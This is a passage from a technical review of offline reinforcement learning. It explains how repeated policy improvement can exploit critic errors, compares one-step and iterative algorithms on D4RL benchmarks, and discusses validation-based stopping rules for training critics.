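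Recent applications of FQE usually treat the amount of training as a hyperparameter. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), which uses FQE as a baseline, tries 50 or 100 Bellman iterations with 10 or 25 gradient steps each, and also varies network size and weight penalty. The settings selected in pilot runs used 50 iterations in three of the six test environments and 100 in the other three, with 25 gradient steps rather than 10 in five of the six. These results give no sign that more gradient steps per iteration do harm in that range, but the longest run has only 2,500 gradient steps, far below the millions at which Gulcehre and colleagues saw critics collapse.

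*DT²* (2026), which uses FQE's policy rankings as a reference for training simulators, runs FQE for a fixed 200 passes through the data. It updates the target network every 5 passes, so the run contains only 40 Bellman iterations. Even with exact regressions, up to 67% of the initial error could remain after 40 iterations if the discount factor is 0.99, compared with at most 1.5% if it is 0.9. The paper also shifts the rewards to have mean zero, which tends to bring the true values closer to the network's initial predictions and so reduce the error from stopping early. In a run like this, this truncation bias may be a greater concern than overfitting.

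Few studies from 2025 or 2026 plot a critic's error against training steps on a truly fixed dataset, and none of the neural-network studies described here separates that error into bias and variance. Doing so requires measuring how much the result would change with a new dataset, which takes repeated data collection, as Fonteneau and colleagues did on their toy problem. Repeating a run on the same data with different random seeds only measures how much the result depends on the network's starting weights and the order of the batches. Li and colleagues, for example, used eight seeds for each curve, but the replayed data for a task came from a single recorded run.

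## When does further optimisation on the same data make the policy worse?

Further training in FQE can worsen only the estimate of the policy's value. In algorithms that update the policy, it can also lower the policy's return when deployed.

### Value error and policy quality

A greedy policy depends only on how the critic ranks the actions in each state. In the machine example, running is worth 10 and servicing 9. A critic that estimates these values at 60 and 59 is wrong by 50 on both but still leads to the best policy. Much smaller errors can reverse the ranking. If the critic estimates 9.4 for running and 9.5 for servicing, it is wrong by at most 0.6, but the resulting policy services the machine forever and earns nothing.

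Choosing the highest estimate also creates a bias that doesn't arise when evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose the machine has ten speeds, each earning 1 an hour on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the dataset holds 25 records of each. The highest of the ten recorded averages is typically about 1.31, so fitted Q-iteration estimates a value of about 13.1 instead of the true 10. FQE estimates for a speed chosen in advance would average 10. The overestimate doesn't make the policy worse here, because all the speeds are equally good.

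Further optimisation makes the policy worse when some estimates are less reliable than others, because maximising over estimates favours actions with few records. If the tenth speed earns only 0.5 an hour and has a single record, that one reward exceeds the averages of all nine better speeds about one time in five. With 25 records, its average would exceed them all less than one time in a thousand.

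### Actions absent from the dataset

In the extreme case, the data contain no record of an action, so the critic has to extrapolate its value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, distinguishes the effects of unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions under distribution shift. Training evaluates the critic only at recorded states, so unfamiliar states cause problems only when the policy is in use. Unfamiliar actions cause problems already during training, because their extrapolated values enter the targets.

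If the critic overrates an unrecorded action, policy improvement shifts the policy towards that action, and the next targets include the inflated value. An online agent would try the action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. FQE's target policy may also take unrecorded actions, but it is fixed, so it doesn't shift towards the overrated ones.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how the error builds up. (The study of representation rank, with the same lead author, came a year later.) Let $\zeta_k$ be the critic's total error after iteration $k$ of Q-learning, and $\delta_k$ the error with which it fits the exact Bellman update in that iteration. Then

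$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If $\delta_k$ is at most 0.1 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total error can reach 10. For state-action pairs missing from the data, $\delta_k$ can be much larger, because no regression reduces it directly.

Kumar and colleagues' best-known experiment tests whether the resulting decline is ordinary overfitting. They trained soft actor-critic on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 transitions. None of the runs succeeded. The returns were negative, while the critic's values were large and positive, plotted on a logarithmic axis that extends to 30. If the logarithms are natural, 30 corresponds to about ten trillion.

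In *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the work, Kumar (2019) points to the run with 100,000 transitions, where performance deteriorated with more training, as it would in overfitting. But this run had ten times as much data as the 10,000-transition run, and the extra data did not prevent the failure. Some runs diverged, and others settled on wrong values. The tutorial calls the rise and fall of the return an "unlearning effect" and distinguishes it from statistical overfitting.

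The test is good evidence that noise in well-recorded rewards isn't the main problem, because going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 independent records would cut ordinary sampling noise by a factor of about 32. However, all four datasets came from an expert. A larger sample of expert behaviour mostly adds records of the same actions, and few or none of the actions that the critic overrates. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding as many records with more varied actions would have helped.

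Another comparison in the paper suggests that they would. Kumar and colleagues trained TD3, without any protection against unrecorded actions, on one million transitions from either a random or a near-optimal policy. It often did well on the random data, which cover all actions evenly, and failed on the near-optimal data. The two datasets also differ in the states they reach, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of action coverage. But if the failures were simply due to a lack of skill in the data, TD3 would have done worse on the random data.

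One remedy is to limit the policies that the algorithm may consider. For a set of allowed policies $\Pi$, Kumar and colleagues prove that the final loss in value is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states in the data, and $\bar\delta$ is the average over those states of the largest fitting error under any allowed policy. $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures how much the restriction hurts performance if the best policy lies outside $\Pi$. Allowing more policies raises the first term and lowers the second. This resembles the bias-variance trade-off, but the choice is which policies to allow. Training for longer doesn't remove either term.

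Their algorithm, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with non-negligible probability. Kumar's post explains the advantage with a row of states in which the behaviour policy steps away from the goal 90% of the time. A policy that has to match those frequencies will rarely reach the goal, but BEAR permits a policy that always steps towards it, because the data include some of those steps.

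With data from partly trained policies, BEAR beat both TD3 and an earlier constrained method by large margins. Its performance still sometimes declined in long runs, so the constraint reduces the harm from further optimisation but does not eliminate it. Kumar and colleagues called for an early stopping rule based on something like validation error.

### One round of improvement or many

A stricter remedy is to improve the policy only once. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare this with repeated improvement by putting three kinds of algorithm into one template:

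1. Estimate the behaviour policy by imitating the recorded actions, and start from that estimate $\hat\beta$.
2. Evaluate the current policy with FQE on the dataset.
3. Train a new policy to take actions with higher estimated values, while penalising departures from $\hat\beta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of rounds.

In their main comparison, step 3 maximises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)}\big[\hat Q(s_i,a)\big] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\hat\beta(\cdot\mid s_i)\big),$$

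where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The one-step algorithm trains the critic for 2 million gradient steps on the behaviour policy's own actions, then trains the policy for 100,000 steps and stops. The multi-step and iterative algorithms start from the same critic. The multi-step algorithm runs five rounds, each with 20,000 policy steps followed by 200,000 critic steps, while the iterative algorithm alternates one policy step with two critic steps. All three take 100,000 policy steps, so any difference in their results comes from re-evaluating the changed policy on the old data.

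Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested them on D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker2d a two-legged one. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data add records from an expert. Each figure is a mean over ten training runs, given with its standard error.

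| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 8.6 | 47.4 ± 3.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 75.9 ± 0.5 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 54.2 ± 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 ± 0.1 | 76.3 ± 15.9 | 108.2 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 ± 1.3 | 101.3 ± 3.9 | 82.7 ± 7.4 |
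| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 13.7 ± 1.7 | 16.3 ± 1.6 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 ± 0.3 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 ± 0.3 | 15.4 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 0.1 |

The one-step algorithm clearly beat the iterative one on all three medium datasets, by about 30 points on Hopper. The iterative algorithm did better on random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. Unless the penalty was strong, the iterative algorithm's performance often improved early in training and then collapsed. The one-step algorithm was much less sensitive to the penalty.

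The number of critic updates alone is probably not what makes the iterative algorithm crash. The one-step critic gets 2 million gradient steps on a fixed dataset and still supports a good policy, and the iterative algorithm adds only 200,000 critic steps to that.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues left out refinements common in iterative algorithms, such as critic ensembles and early stopping. This matters most on random HalfCheetah data, where the best iterative algorithm in the original D4RL comparison scored 35.4, more than twice their 16.3. On medium Hopper data, the best iterative score in that comparison was 58.8, well below their 83.3. They tuned the penalty by trying policies in the simulator, which a user with only an offline dataset can't do.

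A known identity explains why one round can achieve so much. Write $J$ for a policy's value, $\beta$ for the behaviour policy and $d^\pi$ for the distribution of states that $\pi$ visits, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[Q^\beta(s,\pi) - Q^\beta(s,\beta)\big],$$

where $Q^\beta(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q^\beta(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$. The improvement depends on the behaviour policy's Q-function, the one that the dataset covers best. It also depends on which states the new policy visits, but if the policy stays close to $\beta$, the recorded states are a reasonable substitute.

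Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, reached a similar result with a different algorithm. They first learn the distribution of returns that follow each state under the behaviour policy. They then fit a critic to the recorded actions, penalising it for giving other actions high values relative to those returns. Of the methods they compared, theirs was best or tied for best on five of 23 D4RL datasets and competitive on many others. On random HalfCheetah data it scored only 4.5, against 35.4 for the best iterative method.

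Their ablation shows that evaluating only once is not enough to protect the policy. When they trained the critic on recorded transitions without the penalty, the score on medium data fell from 71.9 to 2.7 on Hopper and from 74.1 to −0.2 on Walker2d. That critic predicted returns well for recorded actions, but its predictions for other actions were largely independent of the action, so nothing steered the policy away from bad ones. The one-step algorithm of Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise depends on its penalty for leaving the behaviour policy.

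One round doesn't beat every iterative method, however. For medium Hopper data, Goo and Niekum list a score of 86.6 for conservative Q-learning, an iterative method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, slightly above the one-step algorithm's 83.3. They also changed a variant of conservative Q-learning to evaluate only the behaviour policy, and its average score over six datasets rose from 54.3 to 58.0. With three runs per dataset, that is no clear gain, but repeated improvement had evidently contributed little. A better policy could still be learned from at least one of the Hopper datasets, where a method that learns a model of the environment scored 93.6, compared with 42.5 for their own method.

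### How an error becomes a false reward

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failures partly to distribution shift, which makes the changed policy harder to evaluate, and partly to what they call iterative error exploitation. The second mechanism follows from the Bellman equation. Suppose the critic for policy $\pi$ misses its equation by some amount $\varepsilon(s,a)$:

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q^\pi(s',a')\big] + \varepsilon(s,a).$$

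This is the exact Bellman equation for a problem whose reward is $r + \varepsilon$. The error therefore acts as an additional, false reward, and the critic splits into two parts:

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If $\varepsilon$ stays the same from round to round, each round of improvement increases the sum of true and false rewards that the policy collects. In practice, the error won't be exactly the same for every policy, but the argument only needs the errors to be highly correlated. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect that they will be, because the errors come from the same dataset and each critic usually starts from the parameters of the last one.

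Adding a second state to the machine shows why the damage may appear only in the second round. When the machine is ready, the operator can run it, which earns 1, or switch it off, which earns nothing and puts it in standby. In standby, the operator can switch it on or wait, and neither earns anything. The behaviour policy runs a ready machine 90% of the time and switches on a machine in standby 90% of the time. The dataset has only one record of waiting, with a reward that happened to be 1.5. All other estimates are exact, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

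| | Run (ready) | Switch off (ready) | Wait (standby) | Switch on (standby) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in round 1 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Critic in round 2 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 9 |

After round 1, the greedy policy runs the machine when it is ready and waits when it is in standby. Waiting in standby is a mistake, but it doesn't lower the policy's true value from a ready start, because the policy never enters standby from there. That value is 10, the best possible. In round 2, the critic evaluates a policy that would wait in standby forever, and credits it with the false 1.5 for every hour there. The resulting greedy policy switches the machine off and waits, so its true value is zero. Further rounds on the same data don't undo this.

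Under the behaviour policy, the false reward raised the estimated value of standby by only about 0.3, because that policy seldom waits. Under the improved policy, it raised the estimate by 15. The dataset and its error were the same in both cases, and the increases differed only because the improved policy collected the false reward more often.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a 15-by-15 grid of states. The top right corner always gives a reward of 1. States along the left and bottom walls give rewards with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour policy acts optimally 20% of the time and at random otherwise, and the dataset has 100 trajectories of 100 steps. The algorithm uses the true transitions, so noise in the recorded rewards is the only source of error.

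A single reward from one of the noisy states is positive 31% of the time, and an average of four is positive 16% of the time. With 29 such states, some are likely to look attractive when the data are sparse. In the run the paper illustrates, the policy had the highest true value after one round, and later rounds moved it towards overestimated states. Every evaluation used 100 updates at a discount factor of 0.9, which leaves almost no truncation bias, so stopping evaluation too early can't explain the decline.

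The errors in this grid are sampling noise, and enough additional data from the same behaviour policy would remove them. This is not true of the HalfCheetah test of Kumar and colleagues. Policy improvement can exploit chance errors in recorded rewards and extrapolation errors at unrecorded actions in much the same way, but only the chance errors reliably shrink as the dataset grows.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in a neural critic. They saved policies from different points in iterative runs on medium HalfCheetah data, then trained a critic from scratch for each policy on an independent dataset of 1,000 trajectories. They compared each critic's predictions with returns from simulated runs starting at 1,000 recorded state-action pairs.

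The new critics' squared error generally grew as the policies moved away from the behaviour policy. This is the effect of distribution shift, and fresh data of the same kind didn't prevent it. But the new critics didn't have the upward bias of the critics used in training. If distribution shift alone had caused that bias, these independent critics should have had it too. The bias therefore seems to come from optimising the policy against a particular critic's errors.

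However, the new critics in the control had different data and also started from new parameters, whereas the training critics carried theirs over from step to step. Measuring how much of the bias comes from each difference would require a test with new parameters and the old data. The evidence also comes from a single dataset.

### When more rounds help

Repeated evaluation spreads true rewards as well as false ones. Suppose a route has ten junctions and a reward of 1 at the end, and a wrong turn at any junction ends the episode with no reward. The behaviour policy takes the correct turn half the time. Ignoring discounting, the correct turn at the first junction is worth $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, under that policy. One greedy improvement would find the best route if the critic were exact, but an error of 0.01 is enough to hide the difference between the correct and wrong turns at the first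 junction. Once the policy has improved to take the correct turn at every later junction, a new evaluation gives the correct turn at the first junction a value of 1.

Whether more rounds help therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the signal that one round leaves unused. In a second version of their grid world, Brandfonbrener and colleagues replaced the optimal part of the behaviour policy with a policy that always moves down or left, towards the noisy walls. The dataset then had more records of the noisy states, and the behaviour policy's values carried less information about the distant reward. Several rounds did much better than one in this version, with the same grid, number of records and algorithm as before.

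Random HalfCheetah data seem to be a similar case, with broad coverage and a poor behaviour policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium trajectories in datasets of constant size, raising the medium share from none to all in seven steps, to see how soon the one-step algorithm would overtake the iterative one. The iterative algorithm was better on purely random data, but a surprisingly small share of medium trajectories was enough to put the one-step algorithm ahead.

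They advise considering more rounds when the dataset is large and covers states and actions well, and preferring one round when the behaviour policy is already fairly good but narrow. They offer this as intuition, without a theorem or a threshold. An analyst can easily measure a dataset's size, but will find it harder to judge how well it covers policies that don't exist yet.

The clearest practical reason to want more rounds is stitching, which means combining good parts of different trajectories. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an algorithm can do this even when the dataset contains no complete example of good behaviour. If one trajectory leads from the entrance of a maze to the middle and another from the middle to the exit, a good policy can follow the first and then the second. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair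 and Levine, 2021) reports that one-step methods work well on simple locomotion tasks but very poorly on maze tasks that require stitching.

### Repeated backups over recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, passes values back over many steps without ever asking the critic about an unrecorded action. It learns two functions. The state value $V(s)$ summarises the critic's values for the actions recorded in state $s$, with more weight on the high ones. The critic $Q(s,a)$ then fits the usual target with $V$ in place of the next action's value:

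$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \min_Q\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Both averages run over the dataset. The first loss gives weight $\tau$ to values above $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ to values below it, and its solution is called an expectile. With $\tau = 0.5$, the expectile is the mean, and the procedure is ordinary FQE for the behaviour policy. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. If two equally common actions are worth 10 and 9, the expectile is $9 + \tau$.

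Kostrikov and colleagues use two functions because, with only one, the expectile would apply directly to targets containing the next state, and a single lucky transition would make an action look better than it is. The second loss averages over next states first, so the expectile is taken over actions only.

The algorithm trains a policy after the critic has converged or alongside it. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with larger weights for actions whose $Q$ exceeds $V$. The critic's updates don't use this policy, so training the policy for longer can't make the critic worse.

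The method trains the critic without extrapolating to unrecorded actions, but it can still exploit errors at recorded ones. In the standby example with $\tau = 0.9$, the critic's value is 9.8 for running the machine and 8.5 for switching it off. With $\tau = 0.99$, switching off has the higher value, 11.5 against 11.3, because the single false reward now dominates the value of standby. The choice of $\tau$ therefore has some of the same consequences as the number of improvement rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between using the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise.

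Coverage also matters. At $\tau = 0.9$, if an action with value 10 makes up a tenth of the records and the rest have value 9, the expectile is only 9.5. A higher $\tau$ would bring it closer to 10, but rare actions also have the least reliable value estimates.

### Several policy steps on one critic

Improvement can also proceed in several stages without a new evaluation after each. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, study this approach, which they call multi-step proximal policy improvement. They start from TD3+BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, and replace its one policy network with a chain. The first network stays close to the recorded actions, and each later one stays close to the network before it, a step they call re-centring.

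With $\nu(s)$ as the action to stay close to, each network $\mu$ in the chain minimises

$$-2h\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s,\mu(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu(s)-\nu(s)\|^2}{n_a}\right],$$

where $\bar Q$ is the critic rescaled to a standard size and $n_a$ is the number of action dimensions. A larger $h$ allows a longer move towards actions that the critic rates highly. The sum of the $h$ values over the chain is the total horizon $T$, so a chain of four has $h = T/4$. TD3+BC is a chain of one. All the networks share one critic, whose targets use only the first network's actions, and the last network is the policy that the user runs.

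Several short steps can end at a point that no single step reaches. Choi and colleagues show this by minimising $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)$ from the point $(1,1)$. One step of size $h$ leads to $\big(\tfrac{1}{1+h}, \tfrac{1}{1+2h}\big)$, and two steps of size 1 lead to $\big(\tfrac14, \tfrac19\big)$. A single step must have size 3 to bring the first coordinate to $\tfrac14$, which brings the second to $\tfrac17$ rather than $\tfrac19$. The example doesn't show which endpoint gives the better policy when the critic is wrong.

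They then trained chains of one to four networks on nine D4RL datasets, with 18 values of $T$ and a million updates per run. The table gives mean scores over all nine datasets.

| Total horizon $T$ | TD3+BC | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

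At intermediate horizons, the score with four stages was nearly double that of TD3+BC. More stages delayed the failure, but every version deteriorated at large horizons. With four stages, 37.5% of the combinations of dataset and large horizon had a mean score below 20, compared with 66.7% for TD3+BC.

The gap of 38 points overstates the benefit to someone who can choose the horizon $T$ for each method. TD3+BC had its best average at $T = 1.5$, below the intermediate range, whereas the four-stage method did best at $T = 4$. Choi and colleagues set these ranges after seeing the results. When they chose each method's best $T$ on two of the three simulated robots and tested it on the third, the four-stage method averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8. The four-stage method scored 17.1 points higher than TD3+BC on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

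Much of the remaining gap at a given $T$ comes from the first network. Because later networks don't influence the critic, the first one in a chain of four is effectively TD3+BC with a quarter of the total horizon. At intermediate horizons, this network averaged 70.4, 28.5 points above TD3+BC at the full horizon. The last network averaged 79.6, but the 95% interval for the further gain of 9.1 points runs from −5.4 to 23.6, so the later networks may have added nothing on average.

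To test whether re-centring accounts for that further gain, Choi and colleagues trained two versions of the four-stage chain with the same step size and number of policy updates. In one version, each network stayed close to its predecessor, and in the other, the last three all stayed close to the first. Re-centring changed the score by −0.73 points on average, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 24.9 points on medium Hopper data to a loss of 32.8 on expert HalfCheetah data.

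Re-centring alone therefore can't explain the aggregate gain. A more likely explanation is that the chain separates two roles that a single network fills in TD3+BC. A conservative policy supplies the critic's targets, and a less conservative one selects the actions. Consistent with this, the first network's actions stayed closer to the recorded next actions than the TD3+BC policy's did at the same total horizon, while the last network's actions were further away than the first's. Choi and colleagues caution that these distances don't establish that the critic was more accurate.

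Too much policy improvement can lower returns even when the bolder policy is kept out of the critic's targets. Choi and colleagues also built chains on critics trained with implicit Q-learning, whose targets don't depend on any policy. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah with $T = 1.5$, a single stage trained by weighted imitation kept a high return, while the deeper chains collapsed. The extra stages could not have corrupted the critic, so the collapse must have come from how they used it.

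## How can one decide when to stop without knowing the true value?

The researchers who saw critics and policies get worse used a simulator to measure the decline. The perfect stopping rules in the 2019 study by Fu, Kumar and colleagues also required the true errors or returns. An analyst with only an offline dataset has neither a simulator nor these true values. In supervised learning, the usual substitute is validation, which means holding back part of the data, measuring the prediction error on it during training, and keeping the version with the lowest error.

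When fitting a critic, held-out error can show when to stop the gradient steps within a single regression, because the targets are fixed. Tang and Wiens used it that way in their sepsis simulator. It can't choose the number of Bellman iterations $K$ in the same way, because the critics after 50 and after 100 iterations have different targets. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) distinguish fixed-target from variable-target error. Fixed-target error compares $Q_k$ with targets computed from $Q_{k-1}$. Choosing among finished critics requires variable-target error, which compares a critic with targets computed from the critic itself.

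### What held-out TD error measures

Write $y = r + \gamma Q(s',\pi)$ for the one-step target, where $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the target policy's actions. Let $\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$ be the expected value of $y$ given the state and action. The difference $Q - \mathcal{T}Q$ is the Bellman error, which is zero everywhere only for the true Q-function. The squared TD error expands to

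$$(Q-y)^2 = (Q-\mathcal{T}Q)^2 + 2\,(Q-\mathcal{T}Q)(\mathcal{T}Q-y) + (\mathcal{T}Q-y)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero, because $y$ averages to $\mathcal{T}Q$ for each state-action pair. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q-\mathcal{T}Q)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(r+\gamma Q(s',\pi)\,\big|\,s,a\big)\big].$$

Zitovsky and colleagues prove the same identity for Q-learning, with a maximum over next actions. The noise term in this identity contains $Q$, so a critic can lower it by giving different next states similar values. In ordinary regression, the noise term is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.

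Suppose a coin toss leads to a winning state with reward 10 or a losing state with reward 0, and the episode ends after either one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the toss has a value of 4.5. Half of the held-out records start at the toss, and a quarter start in each of the other states. The table compares the correct critic with one that assigns 8 to the winning state and 2 to the losing state.

| Critic | Squared Bellman error | Noise term | Squared TD error |
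|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 4.5, 10, 0 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Flattened: 4.5, 8, 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Validation would select the flattened critic even with unlimited held-out data. The noise term would cancel if every record had a second, independent reward and next state, because the product $(Q-y_1)(Q-y_2)$ averages to the squared Bellman error. Offline datasets rarely contain such pairs, which researchers call the double-sampling problem. The noise term is zero in a deterministic environment, and it doesn't affect the selection in the one-state problem, where the next state never varies and only the reward noise remains.

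Two difficulties would remain even without the noise. The first is that the held-out records come from the behaviour policy. When the target policy acts differently, the state-action pairs that matter most are rare in those records, so errors on them barely affect the held-out loss, as with the rare direction in the regression example.

A small Bellman error also permits a large value error. Zitovsky and colleagues bound the distance to the optimal Q-function $Q^*$. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\psi$ of the data distribution, and the root mean squared Bellman error is $\epsilon$, then

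$$\|Q-Q^*\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\psi = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is about 3,200, so a Bellman error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 32. In their experiment on a problem with four states, the candidate with the lowest error among those with high Bellman errors earned a return of only 0.185, while another in that group earned 0.953. After they added candidates with errors near zero, the top-ranked ones all performed close to the optimum. The Bellman error is therefore a useful guide only when at least one candidate is nearly right.

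### A fixed reference for the behaviour policy's critic

One way to stop the targets from moving is to train a reference critic once and compare everything with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, do this for the behaviour policy's critic in a one-step algorithm. (The lead author is not the Li of the study of validation TD error.) Their procedure has four steps:

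1. Train a critic on the whole dataset for 2 million gradient steps and treat its values as the truth.
2. Split the dataset at random into 95% for training and 5% for validation.
3. Train a new critic on the 95%, and track its mean squared difference from the reference on the 5%.
4. Choose a number of gradient steps at which this difference is low.

On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the difference generally fell and then rose, which Li and colleagues describe as overfitting. No single number of steps would have suited every dataset. They chose 200,000 for HalfCheetah's medium data, 1.5 million for its medium-replay data (the records gathered while a policy was learning), and between 300,000 and 700,000 for most of the others.

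The reference is the weak point because it has trained on the validation records, and for longer than the procedure recommends on any of the nine datasets. If 2 million steps is too many for the new critic, it is probably too many for the reference too. A rising difference may then show only that two overtrained critics have fitted different noise. Each curve averages two splits with one random seed. The reference was also an ordinary network, while the critics in the main experiments used an architecture that predicts a whole distribution of returns, so the best number of steps may differ.

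The method that used these critics scored a total of 757.0 on the nine datasets, compared with 716.0 for the one-step algorithm of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose critic trained for 2 million steps on every dataset. But the two methods also improve the policy differently, so the gap is only weak evidence about the stopping rule.

An analyst could apply the same procedure to FQE for another target policy. The reference would then contain extrapolated values wherever the target policy takes actions that are not in the data, so agreement with it would not be evidence that the estimate is accurate.

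### A falling Q-value in conservative methods

Some algorithms show signs of trouble in the critic's own values. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use such a sign for conservative Q-learning, whose critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

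The averages marked $\mathcal{D}$ are taken over the dataset, and $\mu$ gives more probability to actions with high estimated values. The first part therefore lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises those of recorded actions. To decide when to stop, the analyst plots the average Q-value over the recorded pairs during training. If it rises and then falls, the run is overfitting, and the analyst should keep the latest checkpoint at the peak. If the policy updates more slowly than the critic, the checkpoint just after the peak may be better.

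Kumar and colleagues attribute the fall to the penalty, which lowers the values of the policy's actions. Those values enter the targets, so after enough updates the values of the recorded pairs fall too. By then the recorded actions have the highest values in their states, so policy improvement moves the policy back towards the behaviour policy and loses the earlier gains.

In two simulated robot tasks, this rise and fall was clearest in runs with 50 or 100 trajectories, and the checkpoints near the peak were close to the best of the run. For a pick-and-place task on a real robot arm, the dataset held 200 trajectories, 35% of them successful, and the rule selected epoch 50.

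| Checkpoint | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Epoch 50 (selected) | 7 of 9 |
| Epoch 75 | 4 of 9 |
| Epoch 100 | 4 of 9 |
| Epoch 200 | 2 of 9 |

With only nine attempts, epoch 50 would lead epoch 75 by at least this much about one time in six even if the two were equally good. The drop to 2 of 9 at epoch 200 is harder to explain by chance.

The same workflow has a rough test for the opposite mistake, underfitting. Kumar and colleagues multiply the training TD error by the horizon and compare the result with the range of possible values. In a task with a horizon of 30, rewards of 0 or 1, and ten or more kinds of object, the TD error was between 1 and 2. Multiplying by 30 gives an estimated value error of 30 to 60, but true values can differ by at most 30, so they concluded that the critic was underfitting.

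The falling average depends on the conservative penalty, though Kumar and colleagues also adapted the workflow to a method that penalises departures from the behaviour policy. FQE has neither penalty. In the one-state problem with 100 records, its estimate moves steadily towards its limit and does not change direction at iteration 69, where the expected error is lowest.

### Removing the noise from the Bellman error

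The noise term disappears if the analyst replaces each noisy target with an estimate of its average. Supervised Bellman Validation, the method that Zitovsky and colleagues propose, obtains this estimate with an extra regression:

1. Split the trajectories, 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Train the candidate critics on the training part. The candidates can be checkpoints of one run.
3. For each candidate, compute its one-step targets on the training part and fit a second network to predict them from the state and action.
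4. Average the squared difference between the candidate and its second network over the validation part, and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

In the coin-toss example, the second regression would predict 4.5 for the toss under both critics. The corrected errors would then be 0 and 2, which ranks the critics correctly. The targets in step 3 don't change while the second network trains, so the analyst can tune that network by ordinary validation. The published method is for Q-learning with a finite set of actions, but the same steps apply to a fixed target policy if the analyst replaces the maximum with the average over the policy's actions.

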